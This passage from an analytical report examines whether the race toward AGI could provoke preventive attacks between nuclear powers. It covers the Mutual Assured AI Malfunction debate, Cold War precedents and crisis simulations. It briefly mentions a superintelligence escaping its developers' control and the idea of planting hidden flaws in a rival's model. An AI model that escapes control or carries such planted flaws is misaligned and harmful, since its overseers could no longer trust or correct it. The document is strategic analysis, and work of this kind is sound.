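| How well an attack would work | AGI to depend on a few vulnerable data centres | Dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres |
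| What an attack would cost | A limited strike to stay limited | Escalation to general war |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | The rival to fight, or make extreme demands, once it is stronger | Tolerable relations with a stronger rival |

Burdette and Demelash conclude that attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will transform growth and military power and that whoever gets it first will quickly gain a lasting lead (the table's first row). According to Mueller, enthusiasts think AGI could give its owner unstoppable attacks, defences that even a large nuclear strike cannot penetrate, explosive growth, and the means to manipulate an enemy's politics. A leader who believes even half of this has a motive to attack a rival's programme. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, and that this could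 sometimes prove unworkable.

Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on a preventive attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. The second belief is much harder to hold when the rival has nuclear weapons, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

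They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have new ways to attack. If the United States reached AGI first, the greater danger might therefore be an American attack to stop China from catching up, rather than the usual scenario of China attacking out of fear of an American lead.

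American analysts are already discussing attacks on Chinese AI projects. In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington run an exercise on what might lead it to block a Chinese AGI project, and by what means. He includes strikes on data centres among the options worth studying. He has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, so the motive would be to prevent a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely motive for an attack.

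Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but it also gives them the beliefs that make an attack more tempting. If advisers keep quiet, leaders may learn the same thing suddenly in a crisis, when they have had no time to work out a response.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep rivals from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability.

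*Superintelligence Strategy* starts with a state racing to build superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. That state could lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain power that no other state may be able to resist. Both outcomes threaten rivals' survival, so rivals gain nothing by waiting to see which occurs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that rivals "will act to disable threatening AI projects". They also think sabotage would be fairly easy, because frontier AI depends on large concentrations of computing power that spies can find and saboteurs can damage. They expect that a government that understands this will not make an open bid for dominance. For the same reason, they warn against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they expect would typically lead to extreme escalation.

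The threatened responses range from covertly spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physically attacking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this form of deterrence will arise without anyone designing it, but that states must work to keep it stable. They argue that rivals should discuss how a confrontation might escalate and find ways to verify what each is doing. Each state must be able to observe the other's projects well and sabotage them effectively. States should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They also need to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, or they may attack a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

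The comparison with MAD is partly misleading because a nuclear deterrent threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack on a state that has not yet attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM requires both sides' AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack, but Schelling wanted both sides' weapons to be safe so that neither would need to rush to use them.

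Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Hendrycks and his co-authors blur a prediction with a recommendation. In a comment on the article, a defender of MAIM concedes that Hendrycks's paper could have been clearer and separates the two. The prediction is that states will sabotage a rival's project if it threatens to open a large gap in capability or seems likely to escape control, because they have the means and the motive. The recommendation is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if technology makes AI projects easier to hide or protect.

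In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his rough probability for each. He uses "artificial superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. For simplicity, he assumes the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose its government or its great-power status if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
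| If so, China acts against American AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM works as a prediction. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That is hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, though much of the difference may come from definitions, since Delaney counts cyberattacks, which need not lead to war. His result is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If each were ten points lower, the chance that MAIM works would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, 39%.

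Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in September 2025. Delaney collected the arguments for and against each claim, drawing on their response, the original paper and several critiques. He does not endorse all of these arguments.

### Threatening a nuclear power

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of preventive attack is credible. In Mazarr's later summary of their case, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack might be risky because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

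One reply is that China could start with measures short of missile strikes. Delaney describes an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage to nuclear strikes. Each step would show the United States how serious China was and leave time to negotiate. China might also offer to limit its own AI development in return, which would make it easier for Washington to give way. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be more likely to escalate.

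MAIM's escalation ladder makes the threat of attack more believable but also weaker. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, so a Chinese threat to attempt one is believable, but it may delay the victim by only a few weeks. Missile strikes could do far more damage, so a nuclear-armed victim is least likely to tolerate them. MAIM needs at least one kind of attack that can stop a project without provoking a war, and its supporters have not shown that one exists.

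Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore notes that a supporter of MAIM might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into each other's projects and disrupt them without violence. But such security also keeps out criminals and terrorists, and few companies or governments would want to give it up.

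The threat also depends on how much China fears American superintelligence. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and that dozens of warheads could survive. This agrees with most of the technical studies. If Chinese leaders think so too, they have much less reason to risk war over a data centre. Delaney also distinguishes between being able to defeat any rival and being able to do so with negligible loss or effort. A United States with only the first ability might decide that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worthwhile, especially if the economy was growing explosively. However, China would have to trust future American leaders to make the same calculation, so the commitment problem remains.

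### The missing threshold

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a government knows what it means for nuclear warheads to land on its territory. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr see no comparable point in AI development at which a state would know it had to attack. They fear that near-paranoid suspicion on each side would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could advance in small steps, each too small to justify a war. If a state moved fast enough, its rivals might still be deciding whether to attack when it acquired a superintelligence capable of stopping them.

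MAIM's defender proposes a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI would help build the next. The defender expects the recursion to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt, and thinks talks between governments and unofficial talks between experts could clarify the line over time.

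Delaney considers even this line fuzzy, and recent practice supports him. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12% or so apparently needed neither. No obvious percentage marks the start of a recursion, and a rival would have to get the figure from inside a foreign company. A nervous government may also find "fully automated" too late a line, since a laboratory that had automated nine-tenths of its research could already be progressing very fast.

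Another reply is that a vague line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft or drones, but Delaney thinks Russia would intrude more often if it knew it could do so safely. The comparison works for milder forms of escalation, where a misjudgement means losing one drone or one training run. It is less reassuring about strikes on a nuclear power's territory. A government that is unsure where its own line lies may also act in panic.

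### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would achieve much. The victim could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere, spread a training run over many sites or put the computers underground. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly do terrible damage, whereas nobody has ever tried to cripple a superpower's AI industry. The threat of such an attack would not make the United States slow down if it expected the attack to fail.

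The counterarguments Delaney collects rest mainly on how concentrated computing power is today. Dispersing and hardening it would be slow and expensive, and the delay might give China time to catch up. China could also plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. If American commanders stopped trusting the model, they would hesitate to use it for military purposes, and the American lead would be worth less even if China had damaged no data centres.

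Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence of this kind could slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. The value of a delay depends on the gap between the rivals. If China is six months behind and sabotage delays the United States by six months, China draws level, as long as the United States does not retaliate against Chinese projects. If China is two years behind, the same attack leaves it eighteen months behind an angry and better-defended rival. Sabotage therefore helps most in a close race, when the attacker also has the least to fear from losing.

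However, a state may attack even if it is unlikely to succeed. Mueller points out that a state has little reason not to try if it would lose almost nothing by trying. A conventional invasion is always expensive, but some ways of interfering with AI projects are cheap, and the victim may struggle to prove who was responsible. Attacks could therefore become common without deterring anybody. This would be worse than the outcome either side of the debate over MAIM describes, because rivals would risk escalation without gaining any restraint.

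Stealing a model is a less violent option. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could stay competitive by copying the files that contain an American system, which might prevent any country from gaining a decisive lead. MAIM's defender accepts the point but counts theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap. Delaney notes that China has fewer advanced chips, so it might be unable to keep pace even with the same models.

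### Whether a rival could see progress in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) accepts much of MAIM's logic but doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and senior American officials said R1 surprised them. There are also many laboratories to watch, at least a dozen in the United States alone, and a breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.

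Spying to monitor a rival's project is also dangerous because it requires much the same access as stealing from it, so the rival cannot tell which is happening. The rival may respond with more secrecy or with false information about its progress. According to AI Frontiers, spying is currently easier for China, because American companies have been lax about security and Chinese laboratories work closely with their government. If so, Washington is more likely than Beijing to misread its rival.

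A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid. A single warning can be weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies raise an alarm in 80% of real cases but also in 10% of cases where there is no bid. After one alarm, the chance that the bid is real is only about 30%. A second alarm from an independent source raises it to about 77%. If both alarms rely on the same misleading evidence, the second adds almost nothing.

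Waiting for better evidence is therefore valuable, but only if the government thinks it has time. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each state fears that its rival will see it as close to superintelligence and attack, and so considers attacking first. Each state's motive has then changed from preventive to pre-emptive, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, with research projects in place of guns.

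Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise that observation is difficult. They suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once AI development needs fewer or less centralised computers. AI Frontiers objects that the tools do not yet exist and might arrive after the dangerous period has begun. MAIM's defender relies more on present conditions, in which projects near the frontier need huge concentrations of computing power. States that valued stability could also agree to keep their computers centralised and disclose their location and use. MAIM would then begin to resemble arms control, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating. Mazarr goes further and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

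### The speed of progress and the time left to react

How long a rival has to notice, check and respond depends on how fast AI improves. Delaney thinks MAIM works only at intermediate speeds. If progress is very slow, nobody gains a decisive lead, so there is nothing worth attacking. If it is very fast, the race ends before the rival understands what has happened. China would probably have time to notice and act if a decisive lead took months or years to develop.

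Mazarr expects superintelligence to come slowly, through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. Scientists will still have to test discoveries, and factories will still have to make things. He therefore expects no single moment to give one country absolute superiority, and thinks leaders on both sides will probably see this. He accepts that they might behave dangerously if they came to believe otherwise.

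Evidence from late 2026 makes the question harder to settle. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. That month the evaluation organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

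In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

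The two companies measured different things, so both reports may be accurate. A model can become much better at predicting code without improving as much at research, let alone at finding submarines. METR's figure also comes from only one company's data, but it still counts against assuming that progress will stay gradual just because it has been so far. Mazarr's argument about laboratories and factories is less affected, because hardware such as satellites must still be built, however fast pretraining becomes.

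The timing of disclosures may matter to a rival government as much as the figures. The acceleration at OpenAI began in early 2026, but the company did not publish the record until late November. If a recursion takes months, as MAIM's defender expects, a government that relied on such publications could learn of it after the best time to act had passed. To learn sooner, it would need sources inside the company, with the risks that AI Frontiers describes. Even good sources might not give a clear answer, since Google DeepMind and one of its own leaders gave very different impressions within two months.

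Faster progress also makes a short lead more important. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If AI capability as a whole improved seven times faster, which METR's figure does not show, a six-month lead would equal three and a half years of progress at the old pace. MAIM's defender also argues that a lead of a short time could create a large gap in power during a recursion.

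Suppose each alarm in the two-alarm example takes two months to obtain. If a recursion lasts a year, the government can wait for both and still have eight months to negotiate or try limited sabotage. If it lasts four months, the second alarm arrives as the recursion ends, so a government determined to stop it would have to act before then, when the danger was only 30% likely to be real. Shorter warning times make a mistaken attack more likely, even if the rival is no more hostile and the intelligence is no worse.

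A rival worried mainly about its nuclear deterrent may have longer to act, since even Pimpale thinks a state with a large AI lead would need two to five years to be able to disarm it. Other countries could observe some of the work on satellites, interceptors and underwater drones, so a government could wait for those signs and then strengthen its own forces instead of attacking data centres. To wait, it would have to believe that the danger lay in the weapons AI might produce, and that the AI lead itself would not become irreversible before those weapons appeared.

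## Historical evidence: how nuclear powers reacted to earlier technologies

Nuclear-armed states have reacted to rivals' new technologies before, and historians can now read some of their internal papers. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union faced a new generation of American missiles and then plans for a missile shield. Decades earlier, the United States had watched the Soviet Union and China build their first atomic bombs. These cases support the argument about AI only if the rival's investment caused the fear and the fear caused the response, since a government may be afraid without doing anything dangerous, or may arm for other reasons.

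### Operation RYaN

In the late 1970s the United States announced plans for the MX land-based missile, the Trident D-5 submarine missile and a stealth bomber, and NATO decided to base Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe. Soviet analysts concluded that Washington wanted to be able to strike first. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) found that the Soviets had reason to feel vulnerable. The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, but fewer than a fifth of its missile submarines were normally at sea, and its bombers needed hours or days to get ready.

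The Soviet Union also overestimated the range of one of the new missiles, the Pershing II. Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 km, but it was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the missile's planned bases in West Germany. Improved radars and satellites had just raised Soviet warning of an attack by American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II would cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes.

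In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB made finding evidence of this its top priority, in an effort known as RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". RYaN combined a search for signs of an imminent attack with a computer model that measured whether the Soviet Union was falling behind. Signs of an attack could have given Moscow a motive for pre-emption, and signs of falling behind a motive for preventive war.

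According to the Board, the KGB began using the model in 1979, after telling the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power without one. The model held about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It scored Soviet strength against an American score fixed at 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score was 45. The Board recorded a claim from a redacted source that Moscow would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40, but found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to a war plan. It is unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo.

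KGB headquarters asked its London office to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices for warning signs, and required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing to report. Officers who did not believe in the threat sent what they could find. One passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of indicators, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. The reports usually lacked context, so they tended to confirm the fears that had prompted the request.

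In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles (2020) disputes RYaN's importance. Using East German, Czechoslovak and other Warsaw Pact archives, he describes it as a research project that was still years from being usable in 1983. The KGB housed it in a research institute, and the allied services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. His account and the Board's may partly describe different things, since the Board's figures concern the strength score and Miles's evidence mostly concerns the indicators.

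### How close Able Archer came to war

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new procedures and simulated a step-by-step move from normal readiness to full alert. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their alert level. According to the Board, the Soviet response included suspending nearly all flights for a week and moving nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw the alert and advised against matching it. In a 1989 memorandum, republished by the National Security Archive (2025), he asked what might have happened if American forces had also begun to prepare.

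The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, though it could not tell how much. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or retaliate for one. Miles replies that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was coming. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. Miles also points out that when Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false alarm that September, the General Staff accepted his judgement at once, which is hard to explain if its officers were expecting an American attack.

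Miles's argument depends heavily on when the Soviet alert ended. He says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script moved to nuclear use, when a government that feared a disguised attack should have been most alert. The Board says it ended by 11 November, the last day of the exercise, which would weaken his argument. Historians have also disagreed about when the exercise began. The letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) uses a US Air Force report to correct an earlier historian's dates.

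The claim that war nearly broke out rests mainly on the memories of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He told the story in several books, and later writers repeated it. Miles's evidence is broader, but it comes largely from Moscow's allies and from retired officials who had reasons to appear calm. The National Security Archive has since highlighted a February 1984 analysis in which the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. This shows that officers were concerned, but not that the leadership was considering war, and on that question Miles has the better case.

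The broader fear is much better documented. A CIA historical study (1997) judged it largely genuine, and Miles's own sources support this. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. A government can therefore be deeply worried about a rival's technology without expecting an attack.

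This milder fear still had dangerous effects. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. The Soviet Union had cut this to three hours by October 1980 and to 20 minutes by 1985. Submarines under repair had to be ready in 48 hours instead of eight days. In January 1983, the armed forces introduced a special alert condition for a surprise attack already under way. These measures made the Soviet deterrent harder to destroy but left less time to discover a mistake.

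Washington was slow to notice any of this. In 1984 American intelligence agencies stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board objected mainly to their method. It wanted analysts to give each explanation a probability and consider the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation for Soviet behaviour, dismissing a real fear would have been a far worse mistake than taking propaganda seriously.

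### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed defences that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that explored lasers and other weapons, many of them in space. *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, in Physics Today, points out that most writing about SDI relies on American sources. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) instead uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee.

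Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles would destroy most of their arsenal in a first strike and that the shield would then stop the few missiles left. They could fear this without believing that the shield could stop their whole arsenal. Andropov said publicly that the plan only looked defensive and was part of a drive for a first-strike capability. His argument closely resembles Jervis's point that defences for a population can count as offensive weapons between nuclear powers.

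A Soviet government commission chaired by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Yet in July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and one for space weapons. They were meant to give the country the technical basis for a layered defence by 1995 in case it needed one, but no one committed to deploying it.

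Podvig attributes this mismatch to the defence industry, which saw a chance to get its own projects funded. Many of them were older than SDI. Work on Skif, a laser to attack satellites from orbit, had begun in 1976 and had produced no hardware by 1984. Kontakt was a rocket that a fighter aircraft would fire at satellites. The government approved it two weeks after an American test of a similar weapon, and nobody presented it as an answer to SDI. Without access to Kataev's papers, an outsider could easily mistake both projects for evidence of Soviet panic over SDI.

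Moscow's position then softened. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan would not limit SDI. In 1987 he dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty eliminating them. The physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly made one argument for doing so that year, saying that SDI would be a "Maginot line in space", which an enemy could overcome more cheaply than the United States could build it.

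The Soviet Union therefore concentrated on anti-satellite weapons and on missiles that could get past an American shield, rather than building a shield of its own. In the mid-1980s it started several projects to develop better long-range missiles (Podvig, 2013). SDI never produced a workable defence, but some of the Soviet programmes outlived both SDI and the Soviet Union, a precedent that matters for newer plans such as Golden Dome. The episode supports the claim that a speculative technology can worsen arms-race stability. It gives less support to the idea that fear drives the response, since the experts were sceptical and the industry had its own motives. There is no sign that Moscow considered attacking SDI's laboratories.

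### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

A decapitating attack kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union was vulnerable to one because only its top leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Board estimated in 1990 that no more than three political leaders had this authority, and that after confirming an attack they might have ten minutes to confer, agree and give the order. If they failed, most of the arsenal could not be launched. The leaders were also old and ill, and three heads of the Communist Party died between November 1982 and March 1985.

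Perimeter was designed to make retaliation possible after Soviet leaders had been killed. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, the system stayed dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected any, it checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. Launch authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker only if those links had failed. The crew could then send up rockets that broadcast the launch order to missile forces across the country.

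Other accounts differ on who would have made the final decision. In the version Horowitz reports, local commanders would have made it. Soviet planners also seem to have considered and rejected a fully automatic version, in which nobody would have. The difference matters because Perimeter with a crew in the bunker was a form of pre-delegation with automated safeguards, whereas without a crew, a set of sensors could have started a nuclear war.

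Vulnerability could plausibly have led the Soviet Union to automate, but the American missiles of the early 1980s cannot have been the original reason for Perimeter, because work on it began in the 1970s. Perimeter also doesn't fit well with the idea that autocrats automate because they distrust their officers, since it would have given some junior officers enormous power.

Yarynich thought the system made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. That benefit depends on reliable sensors and on links to the General Staff that fail only in a real attack. Secrecy also limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent, since an enemy cannot be deterred by a retaliatory system it does not know about. Western governments learned little about Perimeter until after the Cold War, and in 1990 the Board still saw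 no evidence that launch authority had passed below the political leadership. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, and some American analysts now want an AI-enabled equivalent.

### Preventive attack on the Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to August 1949, and its officials knew the monopoly would end. They first sought international control through the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. One explanation is that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology.

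Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote privately to his secretary of state that if the arms competition had to go on indefinitely, duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

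While its nuclear monopoly lasted, the United States could not have been confident of winning quickly. It had 13 bombs in 1947. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. By 1953 the Americans had more than a thousand bombs, but the Soviet Union had its own and could retaliate, at least against American allies. Many officials also found an unprovoked attack morally repugnant. In the earlier model of preventive war, this means that the chance of success rose only after the expected losses had risen too.

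The Chinese programme looked like an easier target. China had no nuclear weapons in the early 1960s and had fallen out with Moscow. President John Kennedy feared what it would do with a bomb, and in July 1963 he told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied options including air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

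A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. An attack might also miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild what it lost. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that time. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Less than eight years later, President Richard Nixon visited Beijing to seek better relations with the government Kennedy had feared.

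All four of Burdette and Demelash's variables appear in these debates. American leaders expected a large shift in power from the Soviet bomb but a smaller one from the Chinese bomb. They doubted that an attack would work, feared a wider war, and did not agree that conflict was inevitable. Restraint is more likely today than it was toward China, because both leading AI powers can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and China could not when Washington held back from attacking it. The closest match to AI is Eisenhower's question in 1953 of whether to go to war with the Soviet Union, which already had the bomb but was not yet as strong as it would become.

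### What a few cases can show

The record contains no nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that such fears carry little risk of causing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were ten comparable episodes, and that somebody thinks it equally likely that the risk of war was 1% in every episode or 5% in every episode. The chance that all ten would end peacefully is about 90% at the lower risk and 60% at the higher. Ten peaceful outcomes should therefore raise that person's confidence in the lower risk only from 50% to about 60%. The evidence is weaker still if a nuclear war would have left few people alive to study the record.

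Writers also choose cases for their drama. An investment that alarmed nobody leaves no war scare to study, so a collection of famous crises exaggerates how often technology causes fear. Near misses also make good stories, and some well-known Cold War stories are probably false. *Article Review 1024* (Torigian 2021), a review of Miles's article, opens with other examples of these, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

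The effect of technology is hard to separate from other causes. The Soviet war scare of 1983 followed the invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's speeches attacking communism and the loss of the Korean airliner, as well as new American missiles. The evidence for technology's role is clearest where documents mention it directly, as when the KGB cited the Pershing II's short flight time in its instructions.

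The archives will probably stay incomplete. The KGB has never given scholars general access to its files, and the US government has closed some of its own. In 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had removed 15 pages about Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from an official history it had already published. Miles points out that so few cases of this kind are known that a new reading of one can change the general picture.

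### Where AI differs

Hatz finds that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives analysts concepts such as mutual vulnerability, and the places where it fails can help them identify policies that will not work. But it is a poor basis for prediction, partly because AI has many civilian uses, whereas the Chinese test site in 1964 was clearly military.

RYaN was an early attempt to use software to judge a rival's strength and intentions, which makes it a precedent for using AI in the same way. Today's AI could process far more reports than the KGB's model and might correctly classify a blood drive as routine. It could also repeat the KGB's mistake faster if officials gave it a list of suspicious signs and rewarded agencies for finding them.

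The greatest difference may be in how governments detect a rival's progress. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. The Modern War Institute doubts that anything like those filters will reveal the first superintelligence. Even with good information, a rival may take time to recognise it as superintelligence.

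Intelligence about nuclear programmes was much less certain before a test than after it. American satellites had photographed the Chinese test site, but in August 1964 analysts thought a test would probably not come before the end of the year. They also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. Analysts made these mistakes about a large, dedicated programme with distinctive factories, and discovered them within two months, when China tested the bomb. A government that misjudges a rival's AI may have no comparable event to reveal its mistake, so it could remain wrongly alarmed or wrongly confident for much longer.

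## Crisis games, survey experiments and simulations

No nuclear-armed government is known to have faced a crisis in which a rival's AI threatened its deterrent, so researchers have no historical record to study. Instead, they have placed people, and more recently language models, in invented crises and recorded their choices. Unlike historians, they can run the same crisis twice and change a single fact. Few studies so far have done this, and only one changed what players knew about a rival's AI.

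### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the game, in which players made decisions for Green, a nuclear-armed state with a treaty commitment to its small ally Orange. Purple, also nuclear-armed, had a maritime dispute with Orange. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

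CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence and decision making. The other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it. CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever the players did.

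In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. CSIS had graded each option from 1 to 6 by how escalatory it was. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, conventional strikes hit Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and ports that supported its submarines, and Purple threatened to use nuclear weapons.

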